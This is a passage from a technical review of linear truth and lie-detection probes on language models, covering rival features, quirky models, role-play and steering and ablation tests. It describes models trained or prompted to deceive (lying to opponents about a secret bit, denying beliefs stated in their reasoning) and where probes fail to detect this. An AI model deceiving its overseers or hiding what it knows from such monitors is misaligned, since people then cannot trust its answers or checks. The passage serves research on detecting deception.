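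However, the compliance test doesn't predict which probes fail under the shared persona prompt. The probe with the lowest compliance score, 0.032, had the best shared-prompt score of the earlier probes, 0.901. The rank correlation between the two scores is −0.24 without the probe based on "Are you being deceptive?". Eight rows are too few to say much, but a probe's response to wrong brackets isn't a good measure of its response to an out-of-character answer.

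The results also depend on the model. The probe trained on replies that repeat or contradict the prompt scored 0.989 on compliance with Gemma 3 and 0.032 with Llama. Knowing a probe's training data is therefore not enough to predict which rival features it will respond to.

### Training on conflicting instructions

The new probe's training data include examples in which the answer that follows the system prompt is false. One example might pair the system prompt "No matter the question, always answer with No" with a question about whether oxygen has the symbol O. "Yes" is labelled true and "No" is labelled false, although the models give "No" more than 99% of the two answers' combined probability. These examples make up a third of the training data, and the rest are affirmative and negated statements.

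This repair can depend on the type of probe and its L2 penalty. Suppose truth moves one coordinate of the activation by 1 in either direction, and compliance moves another by 2. The true answer complies in two thirds of the training data and disobeys in the remaining third. The mean difference between true and false answers is then proportional to $(1, 2/3)$, and a true answer that disobeys gets the score

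$$1 \times 1 + \tfrac{2}{3}\times(-2) = -\tfrac{1}{3}$$

A mean-difference probe therefore gets all the conflicting examples wrong, even though they were in its training data. Logistic regression with a weak penalty puts almost no weight on compliance and classifies every example correctly. A very strong penalty would push its direction back to the mean difference, and the errors would return. Using equal numbers of ordinary and conflicting examples would avoid the problem, because true and false examples would then have the same average compliance.

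On Llama, the new probe scored 0.976 under the shared persona prompt and 1.000 on all three tests. It differs from the probe for bare statements in several ways, so von Klinski and colleagues added the changes one at a time. Most of the improvement on Llama came from reading the activation at the token that ends the assistant's turn instead of at the end of the statement, which raised the shared-prompt score from 0.607 to 0.898. Chat formatting then lowered it slightly to 0.885, and the conflicting instructions raised it to about 0.976.

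The compliance score stayed below 0.17 until the conflicting instructions raised it to 1.000. The new probe uses the same layer and token as the probe for statements in chat format, so the activations contained the information about truth even where the earlier probe was almost completely inverted. On Gemma 4, the new probe also scored 0.988 under the shared prompt, compared with 0.215 for the earlier probe.

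Perfect scores on the three tests are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers designed the training data to remove two of these rivals. But the tests use new material, such as arithmetic and brackets, so the probe hasn't just memorised the training format.

However, the probe could have overcorrected by learning to treat disobedience as a sign of truth. The disobedient answer is always the true one in both the conflicting examples and the compliance test, so such a probe would score 1.000 on that test. Scoring all four combinations, "(13)", "[13]", "(11)" and "[11]", would show whether the brackets affect the score at all. The probe's AUROC of 0.978 with both answers under the ordinary assistant prompt is some evidence against a large overcorrection, since truth and compliance mostly agree there.

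A probe can also pass all three tests and still fail elsewhere. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 1.000 on likelihood, 1.000 on persona belief and 0.990 on compliance, but only 0.171 under the shared persona prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that there are probably further rival features. The low score may occur because the model answers the follow-up question in character, so a flat-earther who has just said that the Earth is round may treat that answer as the lie.

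An earlier experiment with a lie detector for Mistral-7B suggests that such repairs can fail to carry over to other kinds of text. The detector, trained on honest and dishonest statements, also flagged fiction and correct answers to reasoning and coding questions. Adding fiction labelled as honest to the training data stopped most of the false alarms on fiction but not those on reasoning. This fix worked for logistic regression but not for a mean-difference probe, as one would expect if the added examples only partly cancelled the differences between fiction and fact.

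### Models trained to give wrong answers

The model's own output can also be a rival feature. If a model answers correctly throughout the training data, a probe can learn to predict the model's output instead of the correct answer. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, separated the two by fine-tuning models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and wrongly when it contained "Bob".

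Bob's errors follow a rule. In the addition task, for example, he accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. Combining eight base models with 12 datasets gave 96 of these "quirky" models. They are small by current standards, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's, using the questions on which Alice and Bob disagree. An AUROC of 1 means the probe predicts the correct answers, and 0 means it predicts Bob's. Most probes continued to predict the correct answers in the middle layers, but some predicted Bob's in later layers.

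Mallen and colleagues also measured how much of the gap between two reference probes each transferred probe recovered. The lower reference is a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the upper one is trained and tested on Alice's prompts. Logistic regression on activations for both possible answers recovered 89% of the gap, and 75% when the training questions were easy and the test questions hard. In the easy-to-hard test, the average AUROC against the correct answers was 0.53 for the lower reference, 0.79 for the transferred probe and 0.87 for the upper reference.

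To avoid late layers, they chose the earliest layer where the probe's margin over chance on Alice's prompts was at least 95% of its maximum. This worked well for their models but could fail elsewhere. For plain city statements in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the rule would probably choose one of the early layers where probes rank negated statements the wrong way round. The safest layer therefore depends on whether the rival feature dominates in early or late layers.

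*The Truth Was Never Gone* describes a more recent and even simpler version of this test. The system prompt contains a secret bit, which the model should report correctly to an ally and flip for an opponent. After being trained with rewards to do this, Gemma-2-9B answered falsely on every test trial with an opponent.

A final-layer logistic-regression probe trained only on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with opponents. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. With allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so the training labels can't determine which of them the probe should detect. The low score therefore doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth. Probes trained only on conversations with allies also reached 1.000 at earlier layers, which fits the pattern in the quirky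 models.

This repair also has limits. The probe trained on both kinds of conversation had about twice as many examples, including labelled lies, which may not exist for a new model. The prompt states the bit, so the probe may also be detecting information copied from the prompt. In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. A probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which is evidence against direct copying. However, this model had been instructed to deceive. Three attempts to use reward training to teach a model to lie only to opponents in the harder version all failed.

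Another experiment in the same paper shows that probes with the same validation accuracy can perform very differently on other data. It varied only the wording of the instructions that Llama-3.1-8B received when producing the training data, and left the model's weights unchanged. Two probes trained on data from different wordings both had 100% accuracy on held-out conversations with allies under one wording. On the same set of conversations with opponents, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

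Another approach is to look for unusual activations without trying to read the truth from them. Mallen and colleagues fitted anomaly detectors to Alice's easy questions and distinguished her hard questions from Bob's with an average AUROC of up to 0.95. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) later tested a larger set of methods in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* and found that no detector was effective across all models and tasks.

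### Statements that are neither true nor false

The tests above include only statements that are true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad added statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." A model can't have learned where Staakess is, so they label such statements "neither". They built datasets of true, false and "neither" statements about cities, medicines and word definitions, and tested 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters.

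A two-class probe has no separate class for statements containing an invented name. A score near the boundary may not mean the model lacks knowledge. The invented name may also move the activation a long way along the probe direction for reasons unrelated to truth.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used conformal prediction to let two-class probes abstain. A statement counted as "neither" if its set of possible labels was empty or contained both "true" and "false". The probes still often gave confident labels to statements about invented things. If a probe confidently labels a statement about the location of Staakess, an invented place, as "false", it must be responding to something other than knowledge of that location.

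Their own method trains three linear probes, one each to separate true, false and "neither" statements from the rest, and combines their scores into three probabilities. It also uses every token instead of only the last. A first round of training identifies the tokens that seem to carry the label, and a second trains the final probes with these tokens as positive examples. This method transferred better between datasets than either the two-class probes or a three-class probe trained on the last token.

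The comparison with two-class probes is partly unfair, because only the three-class probes saw "neither" statements in training. A three-class probe may also learn to detect unfamiliar names, which are common in these statements, but a model can lack facts about familiar names too. Real events from after a model's training would better test whether the third class corresponds to a lack of knowledge, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest using such data in future.

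They also found that the directions for "true" and "false" aren't exact opposites, and concluded that models don't encode truth and falsehood symmetrically. But adding a third class can produce this result by itself. Suppose true statements have the average activation $(1,0)$, false ones $(-1,0)$ and "neither" statements $(0,2)$, so that truth and falsehood are symmetric. The mean difference between true statements and the rest is $(1.5,-1)$, and for false statements it is $(-1.5,-1)$. The cosine similarity of these two directions is about $-0.38$, whereas for exact opposites it would be $-1$.

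### Whose truth a probe should detect

Role-play makes test data harder to label. When a model playing a wizard says that a winged horse is a living animal, the statement is true in the story, false in the real world, and not what the ordinary assistant would say. Von Klinski and colleagues label it false. On all three models, their new probe had its lowest score on a fictional persona, falling to 0.693 for the wizard on Gemma 3 under the shared prompt. They suggest models may mix facts about well-documented fictional worlds with facts about the real one. The questions may also be ambiguous in these settings.

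*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* tests whether playing a character changes what a truth probe detects. It compares false statements that a historical person would have believed with false statements that person would have rejected. For Darwin, the first kind includes the claim that a luminiferous aether transmits light waves. If role-play affected all false statements equally, the difference in probe scores between the two kinds wouldn't change.

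Prompts and fine-tuning both raised the scores of the period beliefs relative to the other false statements, but not enough to make them look true. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on answers in character raised period beliefs by 0.05, to 0.43. More extensive character training raised them by 0.12. When challenged, the model with more extensive training defended its period beliefs 62% of the time, compared with 14% for the model fine-tuned on answers in character.

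The paper acknowledges that its probes may detect likelihood or coherence instead of belief. Either could explain a small increase, since a model playing Darwin should assign Victorian claims a higher probability, but persona belief could also explain it. On the Nora test, von Klinski and colleagues' probe for bare statements scored only 0.621, although it used a different layer.

In the role-playing paper, a probe trained on raw text reached an AUROC of 0.92 on chat-formatted statements at layer 56 of Llama 3.3 70B, but was at chance in layers 24 to 30. Von Klinski and colleagues' probe for bare statements used activations from layer 18, so its low score of 0.628 on the persona answers may also partly reflect a failure to transfer to chat format.

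Role-play also makes it uncertain which answers are lies. *Did you lie?* notes that a role-playing prompt may make a model sincerely adopt a false belief, in which case its answer isn't a lie. To get clearer cases, the researchers trained 13 models that state a belief in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers. One assumes the user is female and translates "I went" into French with the feminine form but, when asked, says it doesn't know the user's gender.

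Detectors based on activations or output probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies from the original models, but 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained models. Balanced accuracy depends on a threshold, so the detectors may have ranked some lies correctly without flagging them. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but the comparison favours it because the researchers selected models whose beliefs were visible in that reasoning.

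## Whether the model uses the direction the probe finds

The tests described so far compare a probe's scores with labels, so they can show that a probe can predict truth from the activations, but not that the model's answers depend on the information the probe uses. Suppose one coordinate at layer 15 encodes whether a statement is true, and no later layer uses that coordinate. A probe on layer 15 would classify every statement correctly, but deleting the coordinate would change none of the model's answers.

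In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) told models to assess statements either correctly or incorrectly, and found that linear probes could predict the "True" or "False" output in both cases. They suggested that the models retain the facts internally and switch the answer in later layers, but conceded that probes can't prove this. Testing it requires changing the activations and seeing whether the answers change.

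### Adding a direction and projecting it out

The two standard interventions begin the same way. The researcher gives the model a statement and asks whether it is true, runs the model up to a chosen layer, changes the activation at one or more tokens, and runs the remaining layers. The researcher then compares the answer with the one the model gives without the change.

The first intervention, steering, adds a multiple of the probe direction:

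$$h' = h + \alpha\,\hat w, \qquad \hat w = \frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the size of the push. If the model uses this direction to represent truth, a positive $\alpha$ should make it more likely to label a false statement true, and a negative $\alpha$ should do the reverse.

The second intervention, ablation, projects the direction out. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which studies how models settle on a language to write in, gives the formula as

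$$h' = h - \big((h-\mu)\cdot\hat w\big)\,\hat w$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation. Afterwards, every activation has the average position along $\hat w$, and everything at right angles to $\hat w$ stays the same. If the model needs the direction to tell true statements from false ones, its answers should get worse.

In the three-number example from the first section, $z$ was 1.5 and the probability 0.82. The weight vector $(1,0.5,1)$ has length 1.5, so a push of $\alpha=-1$ lowers $z$ to 0 and the probability to 0.5. If the average activation is zero, projecting the direction out leaves only the bias, so every statement gets $z=-0.5$ and a probability of 0.38.

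Leaving $\mu$ out of the formula sets every activation's component along the direction to zero. If these components are around 40 and typically vary by 2, this shifts the activations by about 20 times their usual variation, so a change in the model's answers could come from the shift instead of the lost information.

Projecting out the probe direction doesn't necessarily remove the information about truth. In the earlier example with formality, after projecting out the best classifying direction, $(1,-1)$, a new probe along $(1,1)$ still classifies four of the six statements correctly. Projecting out the mean difference, $(1,0)$, leaves only the second coordinate, which carries no information about truth. Marks and Tegmark point out that, for two classes in general, the mean difference is the only single direction whose removal can leave no information that a linear probe could use.

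*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes earlier experiments in which researchers removed a property from one layer but could often still train a probe to predict it from a later one. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) therefore evaluates an intervention by its completeness (whether it fully changes the target property) and selectivity (whether it leaves other properties alone), and measures both with separate probes.

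Testing whether the model uses a direction requires measuring the model's behaviour. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, erased the directions that separate correct from incorrect answers and found that detection fell to chance. They conclude that the directions are necessary, but the result shows only that the detector needs them, not that the model needs them to produce its answers. Their steering experiment is more relevant, since pushing along a logistic-regression direction shifted Qwen2-7B's hallucination rate by 9.1 percentage points.

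### Controls

Adding a large enough vector in any direction to a model's activations can change its answers, so the usual control is a random vector of the same length. This control is fairly weak in thousands of dimensions, because activations hardly vary along most directions and changes along them may have little effect on later layers. A stricter control would be the difference between the mean activations of two random halves of the statements, scaled to the same length, because it lies along directions in which activations do vary.

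If a model uses a truth direction, adding and subtracting that direction should have opposite effects. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that adding and subtracting a direction for correctness had similar effects, which depended mainly on how much was added or subtracted. The few answers that changed were mostly to the same handful of borderline questions. The same method worked for a direction related to refusing to answer, so the method was probably not at fault.

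Without such a comparison, a null result is hard to interpret. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), the researchers first tried steering at the point where the model gives its answer, where pushing it towards another candidate should have changed the answer. The steering changed none of 400 answers. They had decided in advance to treat the steering experiment as uninterpretable if this check failed, so they drew no conclusion from the experiment.

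Finally, the output has to remain coherent. If a model asked for "True" or "False" starts producing something else, the intervention has damaged the model and provides little evidence about truth.

### Making a model accept false translations

In 2023, Marks and Tegmark used steering to test whether their probe directions affected a model's judgement. Their prompts contained two Spanish–English translations labelled TRUE or FALSE, then a third for the model to label. If the third translation was false, they added the probe direction to the activations at its final word and full stop. If the translation was true, they subtracted the direction. They did this in the layers where swapping activations had changed the model's answer.

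To measure the effect, they took the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. Suppose this difference averages 0.6 for true statements and −0.4 for false ones, and the intervention raises the false ones to 0.3. The effect is then

$$\frac{0.3-(-0.4)}{0.6-(-0.4)} = 0.7$$

An effect of 0 means the intervention did nothing, and 1 means the model labelled false statements as true with the same confidence it normally has for true statements. For true statements, the calculation swaps true and false.

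| Training data | Direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Mean difference | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | Mean difference | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
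| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mean difference | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The directions trained on cities clearly affected judgements about translations, a topic absent from their training data. On LLaMA-2-13B, the mean difference was far more effective than logistic regression, although the two kinds of probe classified the translations about equally well. On the 70B model the gap was much smaller, and logistic regression was sometimes more effective.

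The pushes weren't equally long, however. Marks and Tegmark scaled each one to move the probe's score for the average false statement to its score for the average true one. For a mean-difference probe, this push is the mean difference. If a logistic probe's direction is at 60 degrees to the mean difference, its push is half as long. The longer push could therefore explain part of the mean-difference probe's advantage.

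The scaling also makes it possible to rule something out. Both pushes raise the logistic probe's score by exactly the same amount. If the 13B model's judgement depended only on that score, the two would have had the same effect, not 0.13 and 0.77. So the judgement must depend on something that the mean difference changes and the logistic probe doesn't measure. (The argument is slightly loose because Marks and Tegmark changed several layers but fitted the probe on one.)

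### The best detector is not the best lever

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions more fairly by giving each the same side effect. They measured how much a push changed the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated Wikipedia sentences, and adjusted its size until every direction changed them equally. They tested three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, using directions of the form

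$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W+\lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_+-\mu_-)$$

where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within each class. This is nearly the same formula as the earlier approximation for logistic regression with an L2 penalty, so a larger $\lambda$ again turns the direction towards the mean difference.

The best directions for detection had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98 across truthfulness and sentiment, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. But when used to steer models towards true answers on TruthfulQA, the best detector moved their preference for true over false answers only 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference did. A researcher who chooses $C$ by validation AUROC will therefore probably not get the best direction for steering.

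These results fit fairly well with a simple account in which only the part of a push that lies along the mean difference affects the answers. A push at 60 degrees to the mean difference would then have half the effect of an equally long push along it. Sadeghi and Becker found that this rule predicted where steering worked best for both concepts in all three models. A good detector's direction tilts away from the mean difference to cancel features such as formality, which helps classification but makes a push along that direction less effective.

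Ying and colleagues found a similar mismatch. The general truth direction slightly reduced a model's preference for correct answers, while most of the domain-specific directions slightly increased it.

### Removing the truth direction from Gemma

Tiwari and colleagues used ablation instead, with the general truth direction of Bürger and colleagues (they avoided logistic regression because its weights depended strongly on $C$). They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct a prompt from Long and colleagues that tells the model to be deceptive and assess each statement incorrectly. The direction still separated true statements from false ones in the activations under this prompt, with an AUROC of 0.98.

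They first projected the whole direction out at layer 20, then removed smaller parts of the activation. For this they used the features of the sparse autoencoder described earlier. If feature $i$ has direction $d_i$ and activation $f_i$, removing a set $S$ of features gives

$$h' = h-\sum_{i\in S} f_i\,d_i$$

They ranked the 16,384 features in two ways: by how closely each feature's direction $d_i$ aligns with the probe direction, and by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" is to small changes in the feature's activation $f_i$. The top 100 features on the two lists had 12 in common, whereas two random lists of 100 would share about 0.6 on average. The rankings are therefore related, but most of the features best aligned with the probe are not among the 100 to which the model's preference is most sensitive.

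| Removed at layer 20 | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| The whole truth direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features high on both lists | 12.1% |
| The 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.8% |
| 16 random features | 0.7% |

The model answered "True" or "False" throughout. The 16 shared features had about two thirds of the effect of the whole direction. They also had more effect than the most aligned features, and the amount removed doesn't explain this, because removing the shared features took away less of the activation's length (5.7% on average, compared with 13.9%).

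The random features are a less convincing control because they match the number of features removed but not the size of the change. Only a few features are active at a time, so a random set of 16 usually contributes almost nothing to the activation, and removing it hardly changes anything.

The shared features also have a built-in advantage, because the researchers selected them partly by their influence on the output they later measured. The gap was smaller when the researchers ranked features on half the statements and tested on the other half. The shared features then flipped 12.2% of answers, and an equal number of features from the probe's list alone flipped 8.5%.

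A feature's alignment with the probe direction is a poor guide to whether it matters to the model, partly because alignment ignores how active the feature is. A feature that points exactly along the probe direction but is never active contributes nothing to the probe's score or the model's answer. Tiwari and colleagues instead chose 16 features by their contribution to the probe's score, and removing them flipped 17.6% of answers. The probe direction can therefore help find features that matter to the model when combined with the features' activations.

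In a test on 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 of the model's answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True". Accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%, so 74 of these flips replaced a correct answer with a wrong one and 16 did the opposite.

Far more answers flipped to "False" (86) than to "True" (4), partly because the model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements. About 12% of the "True" answers flipped, compared with 4% of the "False" ones. The method also contributes to the imbalance. A feature's activation is never negative, so removing a feature that supports "True" can only push the answer towards "False", and in this respect the experiment resembles steering as much as ablation.

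These results come from one model, one layer, one sparse autoencoder and one kind of task. They show that the truth direction affects the answers in that setting, but removing the whole direction left 81.9% of them unchanged. Those answers may depend on other directions or on other tokens, or the model may have assigned them too high a probability for the removal to change them.

### If the answers change

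If adding or subtracting a direction changes the model's answers, this shows that the model is sensitive to the direction, but not that the direction represents truth. A direction that represented a tendency to answer "True" would also make the model accept false statements when added and reject true ones when subtracted.

Marks and Tegmark's experiment gives some evidence against this explanation. They changed the activations at the end of the statement, before the words that ask for a label, so the direction probably doesn't just represent the output word. It could still represent something else that influences the judgement, and their results make plausibility a serious possibility. In the last row, the mean difference comes from text that is neither true nor false and differs only in whether its last token is likely. Its effect on false statements in the 13B model was 0.70, nearly as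 large as the 0.77 for cities. They suggest the effect is this large because truth and likelihood are so closely correlated in the translation data.

The Gemma results are ambiguous for a different reason. Removing evidence of truth led to more "False" answers, as one would expect from a direction for saying "True". If the model had followed its instruction by working out the truth and reversing it, there should have been more "True" answers instead. But the model answered "True" to 710 of 800 statements, so it wasn't consistently reversing the truth, and the direction could still represent truth.

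Sadeghi and Becker computed their truthfulness directions on some TruthfulQA questions and tested them on others. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether the effect of steering comes from truth or from the directions matching the test data. Steering the model to favour words like "No" and "nothing" would also make the true answers more likely, because many true answers in TruthfulQA are denials.

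Changing the answer format would separate some of these explanations, and the random letter codes in *The Truth Was Never Gone* could be used for this. Suppose "K" means true in half of the prompts and false in the other half. Adding a truth direction should then favour "K" in the first half and the other letter in the second, whereas adding a direction for a particular output would favour the same letter in both. Likelihood would need a separate test, such as one using the negated statements described earlier.

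### If the answers stay the same

An intervention may have no effect even if the model uses the direction. The push may have been too small or at the wrong layer, or the model may have the same information in other directions or at other tokens. With ablation, a later layer may also recover what the researcher removed.

A probe can still be a good detector even if the model doesn't use the direction, just as a barometer predicts rain even though moving its needle doesn't change the weather. For example, *The Truth Was Never Gone* leaves open whether its model used the true bit, which a probe could recover even when the model gave the opposite answer. Someone who only wanted to know the bit wouldn't need to find out whether the model used it, provided the probe was equally reliable on the conversations they cared about.

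A probe's reliability may be harder to maintain if the model doesn't use the direction the probe finds. Further training could weaken or rotate that direction without changing any of the model's answers, so behavioural tests wouldn't detect that the probe had stopped working. Anyone relying on such a probe would need to retest it on labelled statements after each change to the model.
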